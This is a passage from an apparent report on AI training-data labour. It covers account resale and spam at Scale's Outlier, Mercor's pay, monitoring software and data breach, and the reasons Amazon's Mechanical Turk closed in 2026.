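Real earnings would be lower, because the worker would still spend unpaid time on training and waiting for tasks. But even on the worst of these deals, a worker could earn a month's salary at Sama in about a week of full-time work, if there were enough tasks.

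### The market in accounts

Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, reporting for AlgorithmWatch, found people buying and selling accounts in Facebook groups. They saw Outlier most often, but sellers also offered accounts on other platforms, including Prolific. One Facebook post led to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, whose organiser claimed to hold verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines.

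The reporters first posed as a man living in Spain. A group member who called himself Felix and had a Kenyan phone number asked for the man's personal details to open an Outlier account in his name. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day. The reporters ended the experiment when Outlier asked for photo identification.

The reporters then tried to buy the account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, and then $50 more. The reporters stopped after paying $100 and never received an account.

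In a second experiment, the reporters posed as a Romanian account holder and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. They spoke to six people in Kenya, where Remotasks had operated on a large scale until it closed there in March 2024. One said he already worked on a Canadian's account and kept half the money. Another showed images of work he had apparently done on an Italian account. Someone in India offered the reporters an Indian account for $25. Few people want Indian accounts because the pay is so low.

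The experiments show that people openly trade accounts, but not how much of Outlier's work is done through traded accounts. Sellers had reasons to exaggerate, and the only account the reporters tried to buy may never have existed. One man said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, one organiser could control dozens of accounts, but Outlier was also catching some of them.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that "every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work", and that Outlier also used behavioural signals and fraud detection, investigated suspicious accounts and closed them where necessary. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier had noticed that it was banning many more people.

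An identity check at sign-up confirms who opened an account, but someone else can start using it the next day. The Spanish resident in the first experiment would have had genuine documents, so a search for forgeries would have found none. American accounts used from abroad had caused the same problem on Mechanical Turk in 2018.

Whether the developer gets worse data depends on the task. A Kenyan mathematician working on an Italian account may solve equations as well as the account holder would, or better. But if the developer wants to know which answer sounds more natural to Italians, the mathematician's choice could be useless, and the developer would have no reason to doubt it.

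A shared account can also expose private information. Four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through Outlier and Alignerr, a rival platform, told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Fortune, 2025). They said such details were more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. Someone using a borrowed account could read the same conversations without Scale or Meta knowing who they were.

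The person doing the work also takes a risk. Outlier pays the account holder, and if the account holder keeps all the money, the worker has no contract with Outlier on which to base a claim. If Outlier closes the account, both lose the income, and the worker also loses the time spent on unpaid tasks.

### Spam from supposed experts

Scale had trouble with the quality of work as well as the identity of workers. Its "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's AI systems. In June 2025 the magazine Inc. reported on internal documents that described widespread spam in the programme between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* quotes the documents' definition of spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes." The last item was particularly damaging because developers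 pay experts to explain their answers so that a model can learn from their reasoning.

A former manager who reviewed work on Remotasks told Inc. that clients required certain degrees for some projects, but nobody checked whether workers had them. The manager also said the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, and there were too few people to track them down. Former contractors said many spammers got paid, and some returned after Scale removed them.

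Scale's attempts to stop the spam were crude. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text. Memos called for rejecting or removing workers from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such rules exclude honest specialists along with spammers, and give people in those countries another reason to use an account from somewhere else.

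Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The former contractors' account could still be true, because Scale could have paid for worthless answers and then removed them before delivery. In that case, Scale lost money but Google's data was unharmed.

It is unclear how much spam reached Google. In a passage reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Inc. asks whether Google's data was damaged but does not report that anyone found damage. The documents are good evidence that Scale had a serious spam problem, but they can't show that it made Google's models worse.

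### Why spam could pay

How Scale hired and paid people may explain why there was so much spam, though the documents do not establish the cause. Scale told Silva that it paid Remotasks workers by the task. If a task pays $20 and takes a real expert an hour, a spammer who spends five minutes pasting in a chatbot's answer can submit twelve in the same time.

| Share of spam that reviewers reject | Spammer's hourly pay | Expert's hourly pay |
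|---|---|---|
| None | $240 | $20 |
| 50% | $120 | $20 |
| 90% | $24 | $20 |
| 95% | $12 | $20 |

Reviewers would have to reject more than eleven of every twelve spam answers for the spammer to earn less than the expert. This example assumes that tasks never run out and that the spammer keeps the account. A shortage of tasks or quick removal would reduce the spammer's advantage.

Hiring quickly makes it harder to remove spammers quickly. If 800 spammers each submit 20 answers a day, reviewers have 16,000 worthless answers to read daily. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can read 96 in an eight-hour day, so Scale would need about 167 reviewers for the spam alone. Those reviewers would also need to know the subject well enough to recognise when a fluent answer is wrong.

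Checking degrees before assigning anyone to the project would have reduced the number of bad answers, though it would not have stopped real experts from using chatbots. It would also have slowed recruitment, and a vendor that promises a large client thousands of expert answers may lose the contract if it hires too slowly. We can only infer whether Scale's managers made this trade-off deliberately.

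The threat of removal matters most to people who expect to keep earning from the account. Outlier doesn't promise work, so a worker may reasonably expect the project to end soon anyway. Someone who can get another account has even less to lose. But there is no direct evidence that resold accounts caused the spam in Google's project, and AlgorithmWatch investigated the account market later.

Strict removal can also deprive workers of income by mistake. Scale managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation. Some spreadsheets labelled workers as high quality, low quality or cheating, and others listed people whom Scale had wrongly banned.

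### After Meta bought 49% of Scale

When Meta bought almost half of Scale in June 2025, Perrigo (2025) predicted in *Meta's $15 Billion Scale Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind* that annotators would probably not benefit. Google and OpenAI stopped sending work to Scale, which cut 200 employees and 500 contractors a month later.

Those 500 contractors can't have included everyone on Outlier who lost work. A platform that does not guarantee tasks does not need to dismiss anyone when a client leaves. Its workers log in, find what they call an "empty queue", and are not counted as layoffs.

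Five current and former contractors complained to Business Insider of lower pay, less work and long unpaid sessions to join new projects, according to Briefly's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. It also reports that workers were increasingly leaving the platform. Having less work lowers a worker's effective wage because the unpaid preparation is spread over fewer paid hours. For example, a worker who spends five unpaid hours preparing for a project that pays $20 an hour effectively earns $17.78 an hour if the project provides 40 hours of tasks, but $13.33 if it provides only ten.

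Scale told Silva that it remained independent and that there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities". Five accounts are too few to establish how pay changed across the platform. But losing a client that provided about a fifth of revenue probably affected the supply of tasks, unless other clients quickly replaced it.

Work on Scale's projects was also unstable before Meta's investment. Ettinger's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* describes an earlier cut of more than 1,000 people, some of whom said they were disconnected while typing. Scale attributed the cut to a "shift in business strategy" and said it was not a layoff, because it affected only contractors on particular projects.

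### Identity checks and privacy complaints in 2026

Outlier still had more than 900,000 freelance workers in October 2026, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a March 2026 privacy policy that allowed identity checks well beyond a document at sign-up. Scale could collect selfies and facial measurements and keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the platform.

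Some projects also take an image of the worker's screen about once a minute. Workers who refuse cannot do paid sessions on those projects. Scale can suspend an account or withhold payment when software flags suspicious activity, in severe cases because of a single image. A worker who is wrongly flagged may therefore lose pay for a task they have already finished.

Repeated face checks make it harder to rent out an account, because the account holder has to be available each time Outlier asks for one. Screen images can show that someone pasted in text from a chatbot, but they do not identify the person at the keyboard. Neither measure shows whether an expert's answer is right.

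On October 27, 2026, noyb, a European privacy organisation, filed five complaints against Scale with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It argues that the company tracks workers unlawfully and forces them to undergo invasive biometric checks to earn money. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the complaints also concern workers' unanswered requests for their data.

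Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it disclosed its practices, that workers agreed to them, and that it needed checks to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately. But in its notice on screen monitoring, Scale cites "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, rather than workers' consent. This ground in EU privacy law requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights.

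By early November no regulator had found that Scale broke the law. Workers had also sued the company in California over pay and their status as contractors. If the privacy regulators rule against Scale, it may have to find a less intrusive way to confirm that the person who passed the identity check is still doing the work.

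## Mercor: hourly contracts for professionals under software monitoring

Mercor competes with Outlier, but it pays most of its contractors by the hour and takes screenshots while they work. The fullest account of working there is Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies through AI-run interviews. It moved into training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all been clients, and investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025.

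### From grading answers to writing rubrics

Developers had trained chatbots largely on example answers and on people's judgements of which answer was better. Dzieza reports that by early 2025 the industry was increasingly worried that progress was levelling off, because the models sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the results without a person grading each attempt.

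A legal memo has no such automatic test, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics that approximate one. A rubric might have ten criteria, such as whether the memo cites the right statute and warns the client about a deadline. A person or another AI model can check any new memo against the list, and a memo that meets seven of the ten criteria scores 0.7.

Workers may also write a "golden output", the ideal answer, or a "reasoning trace", which explains each step towards it in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Some projects accept only "stumpers", prompts that the client's model gets wrong. In Mercor's "world-building" projects, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants get their own email accounts and calendars and act out the work of a fictional company. They produce a hundred or more documents, which a second team uses to write tasks that the model fails.

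This shift raised pay for people with the right knowledge. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, so requesters could fill image labelling jobs for a few cents a task. A developer who needs an emergency doctor for several hours has to offer pay that competes with the doctor's other work. A mistake in a rubric can also do more damage than a wrong image label, because the developer may use the rubric to score thousands of answers.

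Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* estimates annual revenue of $1.5 billion for Scale AI, $1.2 billion for Surge AI, $1.1 billion for Handshake and $1 billion for Mercor. A year earlier, Handshake, a job site for students and graduates that launched an AI training business in 2025, had annual revenue of about $245 million. The four estimates add up to almost $5 billion, but this is only a rough guide to the size of the market because they cover different periods, and the figures for Handshake and Mercor are gross revenue, which includes money the companies pass on to contractors.

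### Dividing $4 million by 30,000

By November 2026, Mercor was advertising daily payouts of more than $4 million and an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. Dzieza reported in March that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. Dividing the daily payout by 30,000 gives about $133 per contractor per day.

The $133 average doesn't show how long anyone worked, so it is not an hourly wage. A contractor could earn that much in an hour and a half at $90 an hour, or in more than eight hours at $16. The 30,000 contractors each worked at some point in a week, and fewer may have worked on any particular day. Their number is also at least eight months older than the payout figure. If the number of contractors had doubled by November, the average would be $67.

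Mercor's $90 average could overstate typical pay per hour worked if its best-paid experts work fewer hours than its other contractors. Suppose one contractor works five hours a week at $160 an hour and another works 35 hours at $20. Their average contracted rate is $90, but together they earn $1,500 for 40 hours, or $37.50 an hour.

Mercor and other recruiters advertised a very wide range of rates in 2026. Mercor posted most of the rates in the table in January. The annotator's rate comes from Mercor's *Data Annotator* (2026), an April advertisement. The last two rows come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises an October Bloomberg report on recruiters' listings.

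| Occupation | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Data annotator and reviewer | $40–45 |
| Biologist or social scientist with a PhD | $60–70 |
| Credit authoriser, checker or clerk | $60–80 |
| Finance expert | $70–80 |
| Software engineer with experience of AI agents | $70–110 |
| Emergency doctor | $100–200 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 |
| Civil rights lawyer | Up to $400 |

A job advertisement states the hourly rate but not how many hours of work are available. Mercor counts more than five million experts, of whom 30,000, or about 0.6%, worked in a given week.

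### One contractor's three projects

Dzieza follows a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who had hoped for a stable career in content marketing but found that AI had automated much of the work. A LinkedIn post offering copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her about her résumé over a webcam. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software.

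Katya joined a chat channel where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for an unnamed client. Each task took several hours. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been canceled. Katya had been counting on the money for the first and last month's rent on an apartment.

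The next offer came at 6:30 pm on a Sunday, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. This project had too little work for the number of people on it. Managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Her third project was almost identical to the first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time. She had applied for dozens of projects to get these three.

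Mercor's terms allow all of this. According to Mercor, a contractor stays in the project's pool during a pause but is limited to zero hours a week. When a project ends, the contractor has to apply for another, and support staff cannot overturn a project team's decision to remove someone. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many of the complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

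The interruptions partly reflect how developers buy data. A developer might find that its model is weak at chemistry and order a batch of tasks from a vendor, which recruits chemists. Work then stops while the developer tests whether the data helped. If the developer changes its instructions and the tasks take longer, the vendor's original price is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. The developer may also decide it has enough data or choose another vendor.

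Mercor pays nothing to keep extra contractors waiting, so it has little reason to recruit only as many as it needs. Contractors respond by joining several platforms, but the other platforms have the same problem. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote, in an essay that Longreads excerpted, that she was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

### Who pays when a task takes too long

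On a piece rate, the worker bears the cost of slow tasks and rejected work. An hourly contract moves both risks to the platform, and Mercor pays for legitimate hours even when the work is poor.

Contractors paid by the hour may still work for free to keep their place on a project. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues admit in the chat that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. Chris began reading instructions with the timer off, and if a task ran over the target, he stopped the clock and finished it unpaid.

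The table shows how this affects pay for a task that has a two-hour target but takes three hours. The hourly rate is $50, and the piece rate is $100.

| Arrangement | Time spent | Pay | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate, work accepted | 3 hours | $100 | $33.33 |
| Piece rate, work rejected | 3 hours | $0 | $0 |
| Hourly, all time recorded and paid | 3 hours | $150 | $50.00 |
| Hourly, half an hour removed as unproductive | 3 hours | $125 | $41.67 |
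| Hourly, after an hour of unpaid waiting | 4 hours | $150 | $37.50 |
| Hourly, worker stops the clock at two hours | 3 hours | $100 | $33.33 |

A contractor who stops logging time at the two-hour target earns what the piece rate would have paid. The platform then records the task as taking that long, so managers have no reason to raise the target and may lower it.

Workers also lose pay for time that the software classifies as unproductive. If someone stops typing for a few minutes, the program, Insightful, shows a prompt asking whether they have been working. That may be reasonable for data entry, but a lawyer could easily spend ten minutes reading a contract without touching the keyboard.

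Mercor says that a person reviews every removal and that decisions to withhold pay are "never determined automatically". But it also warns in its contractor FAQ that some hours "may be automatically deducted" before payment. Both could be true if software makes a provisional deduction that a person then confirms, but Mercor doesn't explain this on either page.

A contractor whose hours are removed may also lose future work, since Mercor tells people not to expect to stay on a project after it has subtracted time manually. Contractors have until the end of the next weekly pay period to dispute a removal, and Mercor's decision is final. In June 2026, Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies* said Mercor would email contractors before payment with the number of hours removed and the reason. By November, the policy no longer mentioned the email and referred contractors to their earnings page.

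Some projects switch from hourly pay to a flat rate per task partway through. Mercor describes this as a change in how it calculates pay rather than a cut, and pays for work finished before the switch on the old terms. Contractors cannot opt out individually, and under the flat rate they earn nothing extra if a task takes too long. They usually still have to run the monitoring software Insightful, because Mercor also uses it to verify work paid by the task.

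### From Musen at $21 to Nova at $16

Contractors on Musen, a Mercor project for Meta, earned $21 an hour to tag the contents of Instagram videos and compare the output of AI models. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, and Mercor had told them the project would run until the end of 2025.

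On November 11, 2025, Mercor told Musen contractors that the project was ending because of "project scope changes" (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). It soon invited them to join a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. A contractor who accepted told Business Insider that the tasks were the same, and that workers had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to.

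The new rate was 24% lower. Someone who had earned $420 a week for 20 hours on Musen would need to work just over 26 hours on Nova to earn the same. Mercor said in its email that Nova would have steadier work and higher weekly limits, so some contractors could have earned as much as before by working longer. Business Insider does not report how many hours they got.

Mercor told Business Insider that the publication's information was "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. It added that it had always made clear that the work was temporary. Meta declined to comment. The work's temporary status explains why Mercor could end Musen, but not why it then offered $5 an hour less for similar work. If 5,000 people each worked 20 hours a week, the lower rate would save $500,000 a week. Outsiders don't know what Meta paid Mercor, so they cannot tell which company kept the savings.

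Dzieza also reports that Mercor had removed the help channels and the option for contractors on Nova to message one another, and that they had no team leaders to ask. The $16 rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states but people already on the project could continue. Minimum wage laws generally do not cover independent contractors, though plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that Mercor's workers are employees.

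### Falling pay or a wider gap

Musen suggests that pay for general work was falling. Another contractor told Business Insider that Mercor had replaced an earlier project with a similar one at $10 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. In the autumn of 2025, Scale cut a team of "generalist" contractors, and Elon Musk's xAI cut more than 500 data labellers while shifting towards specialists.

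Advertised rates for specialists remained high. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg article, reported that Surge was offering start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour in November 2025. A year later, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared the median rates platforms advertised in each field.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
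|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | Handshake, $180 | Invisible, $37 |
| Finance and accounting | Surge, $180 | Volga Partners, $18 |
| Law | IXO, $141 | RWS TrainAI Community, $20 |
| Software and IT | IXO, $110 | Rise Data Labs, $30 |

Working in a professional field therefore does not guarantee high pay. Platforms recruit in different countries, which explains part of the gap, but AITraining.jobs still found large differences among jobs open to people in the United States. For red-teaming, in which workers try to make a model produce harmful output, the median was $50 at Mercor, $95 at Handshake and $150 at AfterQuery. For mathematics and science, Handshake advertised $75 and AfterQuery $114. These figures are offers, and a platform with few openings can advertise a very high rate without spending much.

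Mercor's reported averages do not show whether individual contractors' pay changed. Foody put the average at $95 an hour in September 2025, compared with about $30 at rivals such as Scale and Surge. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives an average of $110 for October 2026. A month later, Mercor's own website listed $90. An average can rise without anyone getting a raise. If 30,000 contractors average $95 and the 5,000 who earn $21 leave, the average rises to about $110.

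The evidence of a pay gap between generalists and sought-after specialists is stronger than the evidence of falling pay across the whole market. But specialists can lose their advantage when models improve. Dzieza interviewed a man with a master's degree in linguistics who had written three or four rubrics a week until late 2025, when he could find a question the model couldn't answer correctly only about once a week. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months.

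### What screen records can prove

Mercor uses Insightful to record working time, signs of activity and a few screenshots per hour. These can show that someone left the timer running while watching a film, or had a chatbot open when the task's rules banned it. Monitoring also helps with billing. According to a promotional story about Insightful on People Managing People, a website for managers, Mercor's earlier tracking tools caused hundreds of thousands of dollars in inaccurate billing.

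Occasional screenshots can easily miss brief use of a chatbot. If the software takes three screenshots an hour at random times, and a worker has a chatbot on screen for two minutes of each hour, the chance of catching it is about 10% in one hour and 64% over ten hours. Screenshots will never catch a worker who reads the chatbot's answer on a phone.

A worker can also turn the timer off. A retail expert had to write tasks that the client's model would fail, and managers cut her target from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned Insightful off, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a prompt they could not answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The pressure that led her to use AI had also led Chris to work unpaid with the software off.

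Dzieza reports that all the data companies strictly forbid workers to use AI, because clients are paying for human expertise. Mercor's written rule is somewhat narrower. Contractors may use approved tools, but they may not rely on prohibited tools or undisclosed AI for the substance of their work. If they do, Mercor can penalize them regardless of the work's quality, by cutting or reversing their pay, removing them from the project or suspending their account.

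The records also do not show who is at the keyboard. Mercor bans account sharing and checks people's backgrounds before they start. Many of its competitors also use AI interviews and automated tests to screen applicants. As at Outlier, someone else could still take over an account after these checks.

Since July 2026, Mercor has also blocked anyone who signs in through a VPN or similar service that hides their location. People abroad used such services to get into American surveys in 2018. The block makes that method harder to use, but it does not stop someone with an ordinary home connection from using a relative's account. Mercor grants no individual exceptions, so the block can also shut out honest people who use a privacy feature that Apple turns on by default for many subscribers.

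For expert work, checking the answer may be more useful than monitoring the worker's screen. A client can run a question written to stump its model and confirm that the model fails. It still needs another expert to check the grading rubric, because a mistake in the rubric can also make the model appear to fail. That review is expensive at $100 an hour, and even if the rubric is good, the review can't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

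### Screen images and the 2026 breach

Mercor says that Insightful does not access personal files or applications as long as workers keep them closed while the timer runs. But if a private message appears when the software takes a screenshot, the image could include it along with the client's confidential material. Contractors can't easily avoid this risk, because nearly every Mercor contract requires the software.

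In March 2026, Mercor suffered a data breach. It blamed a supply-chain attack in which hackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free package that companies install to connect their programs to AI models. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis, examines two small files from Mercor's database that the hacking group Lapsus$ shared. The whole theft was supposedly four terabytes, including a 211-gigabyte database.

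According to the analysis, the full database would contain records of every contractor, payment and screen image that Mercor had ever processed. Two small files are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and they cannot show whose images the hackers took. If the claim is right, the theft exposed contractors who had left Mercor long before, as well as current ones.

Mercor needs screen images to review contractors' hours and settle disputes, but contractors have only until the end of the next pay period to object. If Mercor deleted most images soon after that deadline, hackers would have far fewer to steal in a breach, but Mercor would have less evidence if a client later questioned a bill.

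## Why Mechanical Turk closed in September 2026

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk three months after announcing that existing customers could keep using it. The company gave no specific reason, so any explanation has to rely on the timing, research on the quality of the site's data, and the accounts of people who worked there.

### From maintenance to closure in three months

Mechanical Turk was part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. On June 30, 2026, AWS announced that about 20 services and features would enter "maintenance", according to Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026). AWS keeps a service in maintenance running for existing customers but accepts no new ones and adds no features. Mechanical Turk was on the list and would stop accepting new customers on July 30. Amazon wrote on the site that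 "existing users will not be impacted by this change".

AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* told existing customers that they could continue "as normal", but some early coverage suggested a more drastic change. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026), citing an AWS statement to The Register, reported that the site would no longer accept jobs at all.

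On August 25, Amazon posted a banner announcing that the site would close permanently on September 30. Kauffman, the former full-time worker and Turkopticon organiser, reproduced the text. Amazon wrote that it regularly evaluated its programs and had decided to close the site "following an assessment", but did not say what it had assessed. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, a spokesperson added only that Amazon remained focused on giving its customers the best possible experience.

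Mechanical Turk's users had 36 days' notice, which was unusually short. AWS describes a "sunset" stage between maintenance and shutdown that typically lasts 12 months. Profiler, another tool in the June announcement, will stay open until June 30, 2027.

### Final payments

Amazon set out the remaining deadlines in Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

| Date | What happened or was due |
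|---|---|
| September 30, 2026 | Workers could no longer submit tasks, and unfinished tasks expired |
| October 30, 2026 | Last day for requesters to approve or reject work and pay bonuses; Amazon approved the rest automatically |
| November 30, 2026 | Last day for workers to confirm their payment details online; Amazon's deadline for refunding requesters' deposits |
| January 28, 2027 | Last day that workers and requesters can see their transaction history |

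Workers had until October 30 to confirm their payment details. Amazon extended the deadline on November 12, almost two weeks after it had passed. Anyone who missed the new date has to contact customer service.

Requesters could still reject finished work for a month after the site closed. Bad reviews on Turkopticon could no longer deter workers from taking their tasks on Mechanical Turk, so requesters had less reason to be fair.

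### Ground Truth and Augmented AI

Amazon had also offered Mechanical Turk workers through two services in SageMaker, its set of tools for building AI models. Ground Truth organises the labelling of training data. Augmented AI sends a model's uncertain predictions to people, for example when poor handwriting makes a scanned mortgage application hard to read. Customers of either service could choose Mechanical Turk workers, their own staff or an outside vendor.

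Accounts differ on what happened to these services. Amazon wrote that the closure "also applies to" both, and specified that customers could no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers for new jobs. It mentioned no change to the other two options, although "also applies to" sounds as if both services shut down.

Other AWS documents suggest that SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI remain open to existing customers. In July, AWS stopped accepting new customers for both services but told existing ones that they could continue, according to *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* and *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Neither service appears in *Services in Sunset*, an AWS list that includes changes announced on September 29, but this is weak evidence by itself because Mechanical Turk is not on the list either.

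Ground Truth, which SiliconANGLE described as Amazon's alternative to Mechanical Turk, closed to new customers on the same day, so it was an alternative only for companies that already used it. Some of those companies lost nothing in September because their work involved handling personal information or labeling video frames, which AWS had never allowed Mechanical Turk workers to do.

### Four explanations

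Observers have suggested that AI models took over the work, that customers stopped trusting the answers, that Amazon neglected the site, and that customers moved their spending elsewhere. More than one explanation could be true. Each would have affected different tasks first and sent customers to different places.

| Explanation | Tasks that would decline first | What departing requesters would do |
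|---|---|---|
| Models could do the tasks | Transcription and simple labelling | Use software |
| Buyers lost confidence | Surveys and written answers | Pay for people whom someone had screened |
| Amazon invested little | Most kinds of task | Use similar sites with better tools |
| Spending moved to vendors and research panels | AI training work and academic surveys | Hire a vendor or recruit from a panel |

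TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) links the closure to AI systems that can do some of the simple work people once did on the site. This is plausible, since a company that once paid someone 50 cents to type out a receipt can now give the photograph to a model. Yearly counts of each type of task would be a good test. If models were the main cause, transcription tasks should have fallen sharply once models could do them well, while opinion surveys should have fallen less.

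TechRepublic gives no such figures, and Amazon has not said how many workers were still active. Automation had not removed all the demand. Krista Pawloski, a long-time worker and Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC in an interview quoted by The Next Web that some insurance and travel companies were still using the site for data work in August.

**Lost confidence.** There is much better evidence that Mechanical Turk's data was poor. The site did much worse than Prolific in the comparison by Douglas and colleagues and in later studies of AI use. These results gave researchers good reason to leave, but they do not show how many did.

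Several reports on the closure also cite the 2023 Swiss experiment, but wrongly present its upper estimate of 46% as a share of all workers. The experiment shows that requesters had a problem, but it can't show that they left because of it.

Academic papers usually name the site where the researchers recruited participants, so counting mentions of Mechanical Turk by year could show when researchers left. A sharp fall soon after the fraud of 2018 would point to distrust, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. A fall after 2022 would be harder to interpret, because when workers can paste a task into a chatbot, requesters may leave because they distrust the answers or because they can use the chatbot themselves.

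Pawloski told CNBC that Amazon had put fewer resources into the site while competitors arrived. Pawloski also wrote that Amazon had been "quietly divesting for years" in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an essay published by In These Times after the closure. SiliconANGLE quotes a Reddit user who said the service had been "dead" for years and that Amazon seemed to close workers' accounts at random.

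These people could see that the site was getting worse, but not what Amazon spent on it. The site showed small signs of neglect, such as a copyright notice that still ended in 2018. But Amazon began promoting it as a source of AI training data that year and tightened its controls on workers' locations the next. Amazon may also have cut spending because requesters were already leaving. Internal budgets or statements from former staff could establish whether any cuts came before requesters began to leave.

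AWS was also cutting other products. InfoQ (2025) described an earlier round of cuts as an effort to drop services that few customers used. The June 2026 list included SageMaker's Debugger and Model Monitor, which do not involve hiring people. These broader cuts could explain why Mechanical Turk entered maintenance, but not why Amazon closed it so soon afterwards.

Amazon may have closed Mechanical Turk partly because a marketplace costs money to run even without new features. Amazon had to check identities, pay workers, send tax documents and deal with suspended accounts. Its basic fee was 20% of workers' pay, so requesters would have had to pay workers $50 million a year for Amazon to collect $10 million. This is a guess, and the costs may have been small.

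Pawloski names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, TELUS and Prolific as competitors that took a larger share of the market. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AI developers now tend to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI.

The growth of expert vendors does not prove that they took business from Mechanical Turk. Much of their revenue comes from work that few people would have posted there, such as having lawyers write rubrics. Some competitors also struggled, including Appen, which lost its largest customer in 2024. Measuring how much spending moved would require data on what the same buyers spent with each supplier before and after they left Mechanical Turk.

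On June 30, Amazon also ended Ground Truth Plus, a managed service in which AWS arranged the labelling for customers. Amazon therefore seems to have been withdrawing from selling annotation more generally, rather than moving Mechanical Turk customers to a managed service.

The most convincing explanation is that Mechanical Turk's data was poor and Amazon invested little in the platform. Amazon's checks let in many bad accounts, which gave careful requesters a reason to move to Prolific or a vendor. Careful workers would then have followed them, making the data even worse, much as in Akerlof's market for used cars. AI models probably took some of the remaining work, but there is less evidence of how much. Amazon's internal figures could still show that another cause mattered more.

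### What workers lost

Kauffman reports that only a fraction of users saw the banner on August 25, and that news of the closure spread through forums and worker groups. On August 27, Amazon sent a bulk email thanking people for their contributions and asking them to update their payment details.

Kauffman and Pawloski both know the site well, but they also campaign for better treatment of data workers. Their accounts are more useful for understanding what the closure meant to people who relied on the site than for estimating how many such people there were. Kauffman writes that hundreds of thousands of workers would lose the platform and the income they earned there. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers, but this was not a recent count of active workers, and the earlier plugin data suggest that many people used the site only briefly.

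For a smaller group, the site was a job. Kauffman turned to it in 2015 because an illness meant working from home, which few employers then allowed. Pawloski started in 2008 while on maternity leave and went full time in 2012, after losing a job, to care for a son with special needs. Pawloski told CNBC that some people were still working on the site almost full time and were worried.

Amazon's closure instructions cover money workers had already earned but do not mention compensation for lost income. Experienced workers also lost the value of their approval records, which had given them access to better-paid tasks. Someone with 10,000 approved tasks had to start again on another site, where they might face new identity checks or need a professional qualification.

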